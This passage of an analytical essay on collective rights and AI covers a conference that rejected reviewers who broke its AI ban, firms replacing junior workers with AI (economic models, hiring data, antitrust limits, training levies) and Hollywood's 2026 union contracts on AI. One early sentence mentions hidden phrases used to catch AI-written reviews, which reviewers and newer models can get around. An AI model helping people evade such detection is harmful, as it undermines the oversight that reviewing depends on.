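The organisers defended the rejections by appealing to the reviewers' consent, not to a right of the field. They stressed that the reviewers had "explicitly agreed" to the ban, and said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's motives. A promise can therefore serve two of the purposes that defenders of a collective right assign to it. Here it justified enforcement and kept reviewers from arguing that breaking the rule had done no harm in their case. But a promise binds only those who make it, so this one depended on a system in which people had to review in order to publish.

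The penalty depended on the conference's control over publication. Of the 506 reviewers caught, 108 weren't the named reviewer on an active submission, so they lost their reviews but no paper. The rejections didn't improve that year's reviews, which were due six days before the announcement. Reviewers under Policy A used AI less, but they had both made a promise and received a warning, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It will be clearer at the next conference whether the rejections deter anyone. Several survey respondents called the hidden phrases "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can get around them. If a conference can't tell who cheated, it may still control publication, but it will have no fair way to withhold it as a penalty.

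## Firms that replace beginners with AI

A conference reviewer who hands a paper to a chatbot usually already knows how to review. But when a firm gives its beginners' work to AI, the people who would have learned from that work never gain the skill. As Lovett argues about entry-level jobs, the firm keeps the savings, but the later shortage of experienced people affects the whole industry.

### How beginners pay for their training

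Senior lawyers can advise clients because they once spent years reviewing contracts and researching precedents. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call such entry-level tasks the curriculum of a career. Beginners' work on these tasks also covers the cost of training them, which matters to a firm because they may leave.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains a difficulty that the economist Gary Becker saw: a firm won't pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the trainee once she has them. But the trainee gains from those skills for the rest of her career, so she has a reason to pay for them, and she does so by accepting lower wages than she might earn elsewhere. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes an implicit contract in which young workers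 give their labour in return for training and the prospect of promotion.

AI undermines this contract by making a beginner's labour worth less. Suppose a law firm pays a beginner $50,000 a year, spends $30,000 of senior lawyers' time supervising her, and gets $80,000 of routine work in return, so it breaks even. If software can then do the same work for $10,000, the firm loses $70,000 a year on her and would break even only if she paid it $20,000 a year to work there. If she could earn $50,000 in another job, three years of training would cost her $210,000. The training would still be worthwhile if it raised her later earnings by $300,000, but few 22-year-olds could afford it, and minimum-wage laws rule out the arrangement.

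When a firm replaces a beginner with AI, other people lose too. If her later employers would have paid her a little less than she was worth to them, they lose the difference, and clients lose somebody who could have told them when the software was wrong. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, warns that a field may go on checking its work carefully while it trains fewer people who can check it. Checking then becomes more expensive, and eventually even careful fields may do less of it.

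Firms seem most willing to automate the tasks that beginners start on. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some managers read about standardised entry-level tasks and others read about entry-level tasks that needed professional judgment. Managers who read about the judgment tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This reluctance protects some jobs, but beginners may not be ready for the harder tasks if they have never done the easier ones.

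### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees and sort their occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had grown as fast as the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

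Earlier versions of the study reported a relative decline of 13 percent and then 16 percent, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in about a year. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It appeared where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rose where they mostly use it to support their own work.

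Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT.

Interest rates are one rival explanation for young graduates' difficulties. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet question whether AI is to blame. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they argue that the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and that newcomers suffer most when firms stop hiring. But the gap has kept widening for almost three years since then, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

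Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Tested separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they were tested together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly vanished. The two are difficult to separate because the office jobs most exposed to one are usually the most exposed to the other. Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the study has "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker measures of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

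Emanuel (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, attributes 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young American graduates to remote work, and notes that the rise began before AI spread widely. Less training seems to have been the reason at one large company, where people who sat near their colleagues got more feedback on their work. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and hired more of them again when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places.

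Other evidence is mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites figures showing that American advertisements for entry-level jobs fell 7.5 percent in the year to May 2026 while those for senior jobs rose 14.7 percent, but also that employers planned to hire 5.6 percent more new graduates. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thinks the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

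AI probably explains some of the missing jobs, but nobody can say how much. The right remedy depends on the answer, since a tax on AI would not help beginners who learn little because their managers work from home. No study has yet found that the missing jobs have left a field short of experienced judgment, but even the first young people whom firms declined to hire after ChatGPT appeared would have only about four years' experience by now.

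### One technology, two possible economies

If firms go on hiring fewer beginners, much depends on whether AI also creates new work for people to learn from. Afrouzi and colleagues build a model around this question. In it, people start as workers, learn from the tasks they do, and become managers when they have learned enough for the move to pay. A worker's skill grows at the rate

g = δ·(f − τ)

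where *f* is the number of tasks in the occupation, *τ* the number that AI does, and *δ* the speed at which people learn. Cheaper AI raises *τ*, because firms automate more. It can also raise *f*, because managers use AI to develop new products and activities, which need people to carry them out.

Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks and AI does 20, so workers learn from the other 80. AI then gets cheaper, and firms automate 30 more. If managers add 40 new tasks, workers learn from 90 of the 140, and skill grows faster than before. If managers add only 10, workers learn from 60 of the 110.

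Both faster and slower learning reinforce themselves. Faster learning produces more capable managers, who create more tasks. It also gives people a reason to stay workers for longer, which keeps wages low, so firms leave more tasks to workers. Slower learning has the opposite effects, and in the worst case AI does every entry-level task and nobody learns on the job. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. They show that where on-the-job learning is powerful enough, the same economy, with the same technology, can end up in a good state or a bad one, and that cheaper AI improves the good state and worsens the bad one. Where learning matters less, there is only one outcome and no trap of this kind.

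No firm considers what beginners would learn on the job when it automates, because workers can take their skills to any firm in the industry. A single worker can't fix this by offering to work for less, as she could in Becker's account, because her wage alone won't change how much a firm automates.

Profits are about the same in both states, so workers bear nearly all the loss from being in the bad one. This counts against the idea that firms are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If all the firms in the bad state agreed to leave more tasks to beginners, the economy would be richer, but the firms would gain almost nothing, so they have little reason to make such an agreement.

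The model's remedy is a tax on the profits from automating tasks, with a subsidy at the same rate for spending on creating new tasks. A tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. The case for either tax depends on the assumption that people learn only by doing tasks themselves. If AI also teaches beginners, as it has taught customer-support agents, firms could automate more tasks without slowing anyone's learning.

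### A shortage that corrects itself

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more hopeful, because in their model a shortage of experienced people brings the junior jobs back. The following example uses their equations with invented numbers. An industry has 400 tasks and employs 100 seniors, who can do two each, and 200 juniors, who can do one each. In each period, which might last several years, four in ten seniors leave and one in five juniors becomes a senior, so 40 new seniors replace the 40 who leave. Then AI doubles the number of tasks a senior can do.

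| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 200 |
| AI arrives | 100 | 0 |
| One period later | 60 | 160 |
| Two periods later | 68 | 128 |
| Long run | 67 | 133 |

At first the seniors can do all the work, so firms hire no juniors. Once 40 seniors have left and nobody has trained to replace them, firms need juniors again. The industry eventually returns to its original ratio of two juniors for each senior. The people who would have started during the freeze are a "lost cohort", but those who come after them find plenty of openings. If AI instead helps juniors learn faster, the proportion of juniors falls permanently, because fewer are needed to replace the seniors who leave.

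This recovery is possible only if juniors still have tasks to learn from when firms want them back, and in the human-capital trap they have none. The model also assumes juniors can learn without help from seniors, so it omits the risk that too few experienced people will remain to teach them.

Some firms are already trying to avoid the shortage. The Swiss business school IMD reports that IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026, because cutting junior jobs now could leave it without enough experienced managers in a few years. A firm has the most reason to keep training beginners when the skills they learn are of little use to rivals, since it then keeps the people it trains and can't hire replacements from outside. But the losses from cutting training come late, and a manager who plans three years ahead would miss them. In Catrinescu's simulation of a single firm, cutting back on training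 doesn't reduce output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Firms that automate can also reduce demand for what they sell. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model several identical firms whose customers include one another's workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces every firm's sales.

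With the values that they use to illustrate the model, and a wage of $100 per task, AI does a task for $30 and so saves $70. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of her wage from other sources and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the firms' products, so sales fall by $35. With seven firms, the firm that automated bears only $5 of that. Some tasks are easy to hand over and others are hard, and the cost of handing them over rises steadily from nothing to $100. Each firm therefore automates every task that costs less than $65 to hand over, which is 65 percent of them. If the seven decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 percent. In general, each firm automates a share

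(s − ℓ/N)/k

while the share that is best for all of them is (s − ℓ)/k. Here *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms, and *k* the cost of handing over the hardest task. Compared with no automation at all, each firm's profit rises by about $1.60 per task when all automate 65 percent, and would have risen by about $6.10 if all had stopped at 35. Workers lose as well.

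The loss here is of demand, and protecting or restoring demand would not necessarily preserve human judgment. If every displaced worker found an equally well-paid job, demand would recover completely, but lawyers who became estate agents would still have stopped practising law. A firm could also protect demand by keeping all its beginners on the payroll, but they would not develop judgment if it gave them nothing to learn from.

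Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies. The figures below apply their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Best share for the firms together | Does it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 65% of the old wage | 67.5% | 52.5% | Halves it |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | No |
| Tax on capital income | 65% | 35% | No |
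| Giving workers all the profits | 61% | 35% | Narrows it slightly |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50% by members, 65% by others | 35% | Narrows it |
| Tax of $30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | Yes |

A basic income gives people more to spend, and a profit tax takes a share of what firms earn, but neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. The automation tax does, because it charges the firm for the $30 in sales that it causes the other six firms to lose.

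That tax would have to be higher if AI also produced more than a worker does, because each firm would automate faster to take customers from the others, and their efforts would cancel out. The model's assumptions also fit a whole economy better than a single industry. Staff dismissed by law firms, for example, would not have spent half their lost wages on lawyers, so the effect would be tiny within most industries. It could be large across a whole economy, but an economy has far too many firms for them to reach an agreement.

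### Why firms cannot simply agree

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that an agreement would last even among a few firms, because the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Firms can't see how much work their rivals have automated, and punishing a rival won't easily reverse automation it has already spent heavily on.

Competition law is a further obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. Law firms that agreed to reserve a tenth of their work for beginners would be agreeing to keep their costs up at their clients' expense. They would struggle to defend this by arguing that competition was harming the profession. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers,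 which had banned its members from competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe work. Firms could solve Becker's problem more directly by agreeing not to hire one another's trainees, but since 2016 American prosecutors have treated such agreements as possible crimes when they aren't part of a wider legitimate collaboration. A joint training course would carry much less legal risk.

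Even talking about restraint can bring a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because rivals who separately come to the same opinion break no law. The suit concerns the pace of AI, not the hiring of beginners, but clients could make the same complaint about firms that jointly held back from automating.

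Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work could go ahead without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

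Their caution makes sense for beginners' jobs too. An exemption would let firms make an agreement but give them no reason to keep it. In the economy that Afrouzi and colleagues describe, firms would not want an agreement that helped beginners. Firms allowed to agree on how much they automate might also agree on prices.

### Who might have a right to trained successors

Future trainees have the most to lose, but a collective right fits them poorly. A training place is a private good, and each trainee has a large stake in getting one. The beginner in the law firm example would have been $90,000 better off, so if her interest justified a duty, it would do so without being combined with other trainees' interests. But few people think anyone has a right to be hired by a particular firm, and she may not know which firm would have hired her.

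Today's professionals have differing interests. Experienced lawyers can charge more when there are fewer of them, so some would profit from the shortage that a right held by the profession was meant to prevent.

Clients and the wider public fit Raz's conditions better. They all benefit if enough people can tell when the software is wrong, and no client has much at stake in whether one firm trains one beginner. The duty would fall on firms, so it would be an outsider duty. But clients would pay for it in higher fees, and many choose cheaper firms that have stopped training beginners. A right that required every firm to train beginners would restrict clients too, by removing the cheaper choice.

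A training levy could achieve the same thing without mentioning rights. In the law firm example, each training place costs a firm $70,000 a year. If the profession needs one beginner for every twenty experienced lawyers, a levy of $3,500 a year for each experienced lawyer would cover it. A firm that trains gets its money back, and one that hires other firms' trainees has already paid towards their training. The state sets the levy, so competitors don't have to agree on anything. Britain has had a similar levy since 2017, taking 0.5 percent of large employers' payrolls for apprenticeships. The rules have to define who counts as a beginner, or firms will spend the money on courses for staff they already have.

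An automation tax is a less precise way to protect training than a levy, because the tax is the same whether or not the automated task helped somebody learn a trade. However, its revenue could pay for training places, and it would also deal with lost demand.

Both policies depend on a forecast that senior work will still need people. A levy that starts now pays for experience that will be used in the 2030s and 2040s. If AI also does the senior work by then, each place will have cost $210,000 for a skill that nobody needs. A government could then cut the levy in its next budget, but a right would be harder to withdraw.

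A right might still help justify the levy, and it might give some weight to people who have no other way to press their case. Unions can bargain over beginners' jobs, and are largely exempt from competition law when they do, but people firms haven't hired yet don't belong to a union.

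## Hollywood's union contracts on AI

Most people who write and act for the big American studios belong to a union. In 2026, two Hollywood unions signed four-year contracts that limit how studios may use AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, and SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers. Both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the main studios and streaming services.

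### One bargain for everyone

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, employees who do similar work can vote on whether to have a union. If a majority of those voting choose one, it becomes the exclusive representative of all of them, including people who voted against it or never join, and bargains over their pay, hours and working conditions. The union also represents employees hired later, so most of today's writers and actors never voted on whether to have one, although the Act lets employees vote to remove a union.

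An employer can't get around the union by making deals with its members one at a time. From 1937 the J. I. Case Company, which made farm machinery, offered each employee at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, a one-year individual contract. About 75 percent accepted, and nobody claimed that the company had forced them. A union then won an election at the plant, but the company refused to bargain over anything the individual contracts covered until they expired. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *J. I. Case Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1944), holding that an employee can't sign away any benefit of the collective contract, even if she is willing to accept less.

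The company objected that some employees might get better terms alone. The judges replied that one person's higher pay often comes from breaking a standard that protects everyone else, and that a worker who values her own bargaining position more can vote against the union. They added that a collective contract may leave some matters to individual bargaining. Hollywood's contracts set minimum pay and let stars negotiate far more.

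Most of the plant's employees accepted the company's terms individually, yet the union won the vote. So what people accept on their own is a poor guide to what they would choose together, although some employees may have been content with their contracts and hoped a union would do better.

Under American labour law, a union can give up some protections on behalf of the workers it represents. In a 1974 decision, the Supreme Court confirmed that a union may waive the right to strike during a contract in return for arbitration, in which a neutral outsider settles disputes. A union may not bargain away employees' freedom to choose a different representative, because its own authority depends on that freedom.

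### Why workers may agree where firms may not

Workers compete for jobs, so a union is an agreement among competitors about the price of their work. Congress decided that competition law should not forbid it. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 strengthened that protection after judges read the earlier law narrowly. Employees may agree on their demands and strike for them, as long as the union pursues its members' interests and doesn't conspire with businesses.

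The exemption also has to cover employers, since they are parties to union contracts. The Supreme Court has extended it to terms on pay, hours and working conditions that result from genuine bargaining, and in *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) to employers that bargain as a group. Competing studios can therefore accept the same limits on AI, each knowing that its main rivals have accepted them too. The exemption would not protect law firms that agreed among themselves to keep work for beginners, nor does it protect the AI companies being sued over their leaders' support for a slowdown.

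The labour exemption lets the people who would benefit from restraint demand it. This matters if firms themselves would gain little from restraint, as in Afrouzi and colleagues' model.

Labor's exemption from antitrust law has two limits that matter for AI. The exemption covers employees, so self-employed novelists and illustrators generally can't agree on terms together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until their fees rose. A union can also lose the exemption by agreeing with some employers to impose the same terms on others. The WGA can decide on its own to ask every studio for the same AI rules, but it can't promise the largest studios that it will force those rules on their smaller rivals.

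### What studios may not ask of writers

Writers struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. In the contract that ended the strike (WGA, 2023), the studios agreed that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the category of work that earns a writer pay and credit.

Suppose a studio has a chatbot write a screenplay and then hires a writer to rework it. The minimum fee for a rewrite is normally lower than for a new screenplay, but the writers' guild contract requires the studio to pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for starting without assigned material. The studio must also tell her that AI produced the draft, and the draft doesn't count against her when the guild and the studio work out credits.

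A studio also may not require a writer to use AI to write as a condition of employment. It may require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, and the result still counts as her own writing. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for guild members, warns that AI systems make mistakes and may train on whatever a writer types into them, but it leaves the decision to her.

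Under the writers' contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, even if she signs an agreement saying it can. But if she wants to let a chatbot draft her scenes, she needs only the studio's permission. Her colleagues have no say, although her choice might affect their working standards.

A studio could exploit this difference, because the ban covers requiring writers to use AI and does not mention preferring writers who volunteer to. If writers who use AI deliver a script in two weeks and the others take six, studios may hire the faster ones, and the rest may conclude that they have to use it too. Writers' dislike of AI may slow this for a while. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, John Rogers, a member of the guild's western board, said in 2023 that every writer he knew loathed AI. He also said the terms left room for future uses.

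The 2026 contract, which the WGA (2026) signed in April, keeps all this and adds that a company must notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside firm a licence to train a commercial AI system on members' scripts. The guild can then ask for talks, including about any payment to writers, but the new clause gives it no veto.

### "Significant additional value"

An AI performer can be a digital replica, which copies a particular person's voice or appearance, or a synthetic performer, which resembles nobody in particular. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that a digital character with a live actor's voice doesn't count as synthetic. A producer could therefore generate a character's face and movements, hire someone only to speak the lines, and avoid the rules on synthetic performers.

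The 2023 actors' contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before they used a synthetic performer. In the 2026 contract, producers also accept a principle strongly favouring human performances, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. They must show this value in comparison with a digital replica too. This matters because a replica can do almost anything a synthetic performer can, but the actor it copies has to consent and be paid.

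If a producer breaks these terms, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek more than the producer would have paid an actor. The union doesn't need to identify an actor who lost the part. No individual actor could show that she lost it, because nobody can say whom the studio would have cast instead of the synthetic performer.

The clause is weak because "significant additional value" has no agreed definition, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports. If lower cost counted as value, the test would exclude very little. The wording suggests that it doesn't count, since the value has to be to the film and not to the studio's budget, but an arbitrator will have to decide. The word "intend" may also cause trouble, because a producer could argue that it changed its plans in good faith.

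The union had been expected to seek something simpler, a payment equal to what an actor would have earned. People called it the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider it, because they were not yet using synthetic performers.

Suppose a producer could pay an actor $50,000 for a part or use a synthetic performer for $10,000, saving $40,000. The Tilly tax would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $60,000, so no producer would use one just to save money. Under the clause that the union got, the producer has to weigh the $40,000 saving against the risk of losing in arbitration. If the arbitrator would award $50,000, the producer still comes out ahead on average unless the chance of losing is above 80 percent. If the award would be $200,000, a 20 percent chance of losing would wipe out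 the average saving. The clause may therefore deter nobody or nearly everybody, depending on how often the union wins and how large the awards are.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time for a producer who has booked a studio and a crew. One advantage of the clause over a payment is that a producer who really needs a synthetic performer can use one without paying a penalty.

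The rules on replicas rely more on individual consent. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledges that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. An actor who expects others to agree has little reason to refuse, even if all the actors would prefer that nobody agreed. Under the 2026 contract, a producer must have a business reason for scanning someone but doesn't have to give that reason unprompted. Writers are better protected on this point, because a studio can't make AI drafting a condition of the job.

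As an exception, producers may not use a replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and she could refuse to work. Otherwise, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, and consent from a few of them would weaken the strike for all.

### A vote by a fifth of the members

Media City Groove reports that the ratification vote was 91.42 percent in favour, with 19.25 percent of eligible members returning ballots. That means 17.6 percent of eligible members approved a contract that binds everyone. In 2023, just after SAG-AFTRA's strike, 78.33 percent voted yes on a turnout of 38.15 percent, so about 30 percent approved. Lifting an Alaska Native corporation's ban on selling shares takes a majority of all the voting power, which neither vote reached.

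Low turnout doesn't mean that members disliked the deal. Dalton (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers*, notes that people widely expected ratification after calm negotiations, so contented members had little reason to vote. But the ballot also covered wages, pensions and health contributions, so a member who voted for a pension merger may have thought the AI terms too weak. The vote gives the union legal authority to accept those terms, but it is poor evidence that actors as a group consider them sufficient.

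*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members had warned that the contract would do little to constrain the studios, and that others objected to its length. The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual, and the union can't strike over synthetic performers before it ends. When members approved the four-year contract, ChatGPT had been available for only three and a half years.

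The writers also accepted a four-year term. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the negotiators agreed to it to secure money for the members' health fund, which should receive an extra $321 million over the period. This is a group waiver, in which the guild gives up its members' right to strike in exchange for a better health plan, a trade no writer could make alone. Whether the trade was wise depends on how fast AI changes screenwriting before May 2030, which no one voting could know.

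Some protections can lapse if a contract ends before the two sides agree on another. During the 2023 dispute, SAG-AFTRA told members that it couldn't arbitrate claims that arose after the previous contract ended unless the producers separately agreed to arbitration. The union's power to seek damages over a synthetic performer may therefore be weakest when it is in a dispute with the studios over AI.

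### Producers and AI companies outside the contract

A union contract binds only the companies that accept it. A producer with no SAG-AFTRA contract can cast a synthetic performer without notifying the union. If films with synthetic performers become much cheaper and audiences like them, the large studios will lose business and press for looser terms in 2030.

The contract also doesn't bind the companies that build AI systems. A studio has to notify the guild about a training licence, but an AI developer that has copied scripts without a licence has no obligations to the guild under the contract, so writers have to rely on copyright law. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists briefs that the guild's western branch joined on October 29 and 30, 2026 in support of *The New York Times*' case against Microsoft and OpenAI. One argued that AI developers had trained their systems on the work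 of the entertainment unions' members without consent.

Both unions try to limit outside competition by forbidding their members to work for producers that haven't signed a union contract. An actor who wants to appear in a non-union film can give up full membership and pay a reduced fee, and the union contract still covers her on union jobs. But these rules don't constrain a producer who doesn't need actors.

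### Who owes what

The table sorts the main AI terms by who has the duty and who can claim it.

| Duty | Who has it | Owed to |
|---|---|---|
| Not to require a writer to write with AI | Studio | Writers |
| To disclose AI drafts and pay the reworking writer as the first writer | Studio | The writer |
| To get the studio's consent before using AI | Writer | The studio |
| To notify the union and bargain over a synthetic performer, and show its added value | Producer | The union |
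| To get an actor's consent where the contract requires it for a replica | Producer | The actor |
| To notify the union of paid licences for AI training | Studio | The union |
| Not to accept less than the common terms | Writer or actor | Arguably, the other members |

Hollywood's union contracts place nearly all their AI duties on employers. The only one that limits a writer's own use of AI is owed to the studio, which wants to protect its copyright and its policies. Writers have no duty to each other to use their own judgment.

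This fits Réaume's view that a group should hold such rights against outsiders, but it is weak evidence for it. A contract between a union and an employer will consist mostly of duties on the employer, whatever the right moral theory is. The guild could also have sought a rule against anyone writing with AI, which would have bound every writer. It may have chosen not to out of respect for members' choices, or because members were more worried about studios than about one another.

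The last row of the table is also a duty on members, and the other rows depend on it. If a writer could accept the lower rewrite fee for reworking an AI draft, studios would look for writers willing to do so, and the guild's terms would soon protect only people who didn't need the work. The duty is light because she must refuse a worse deal but can still seek a better one. The Hollywood contracts suggest that a right against outsiders can need a small duty on members to remain effective. A duty to keep exercising a skill would demand much more of them.

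### Jobs or judgment

Perkins Coie, a law firm, reads the 2023 contracts as protecting members' jobs and income, which is mostly right. The contracts let a writer who has the studio's consent use a chatbot to write much of a script and still receive full pay and credit, even though she has delegated the judgment. They discourage replacing an actor with a synthetic performer, even if a director and a team of animators think hard about every gesture and people still make the artistic decisions.

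Protecting jobs can also protect judgment as a side effect. People learn to write for television by being paid to do it, and a studio that has to pay for a full screenplay anyway has less reason to start with a chatbot. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* describes a writer, Tolli, who feared that studios would destroy the career ladder he was climbing. According to the article, the stories that a more diverse generation of writers could tell were also at stake.

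The terms that do most to pass on skill are outside the AI section. The writers' contract requires studios to employ at least two writers besides the showrunner (the head writer in charge of the series) during the filming of many series, usually for 20 weeks. This rule will cover more series from 2027. Writers who are present during filming can learn which scenes work and why. Studios also pay $1,075,000 over four years for a program that trains television writers to become showrunners. Both rules would help maintain a shared capacity even if AI didn't exist, and they bind employers, who can easily show that they have complied.

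Whether the difference between jobs and judgment matters depends on what a collective right is meant to protect. A right to common minimum terms fits Raz's conditions reasonably well, because every writer benefits from the terms and few have enough at stake individually to oblige all the studios to keep to them. But that right protects a standard of pay and treatment. A right to human judgment would have to serve an interest in people continuing to think through stories for themselves, which audiences and writers who haven't yet joined the guild also share.

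Audiences and future writers don't vote on the contract. If studios offered generous pensions in 2030 in return for freedom to use AI as they liked, current members could accept, and experienced writers near retirement might have good reason to. That would be a fair use of group waiver for a right to decent pay, because the people giving up the protection would be the ones it was meant for. But if the right also protected audiences and future writers, the union would be giving up something that only partly belonged to it.
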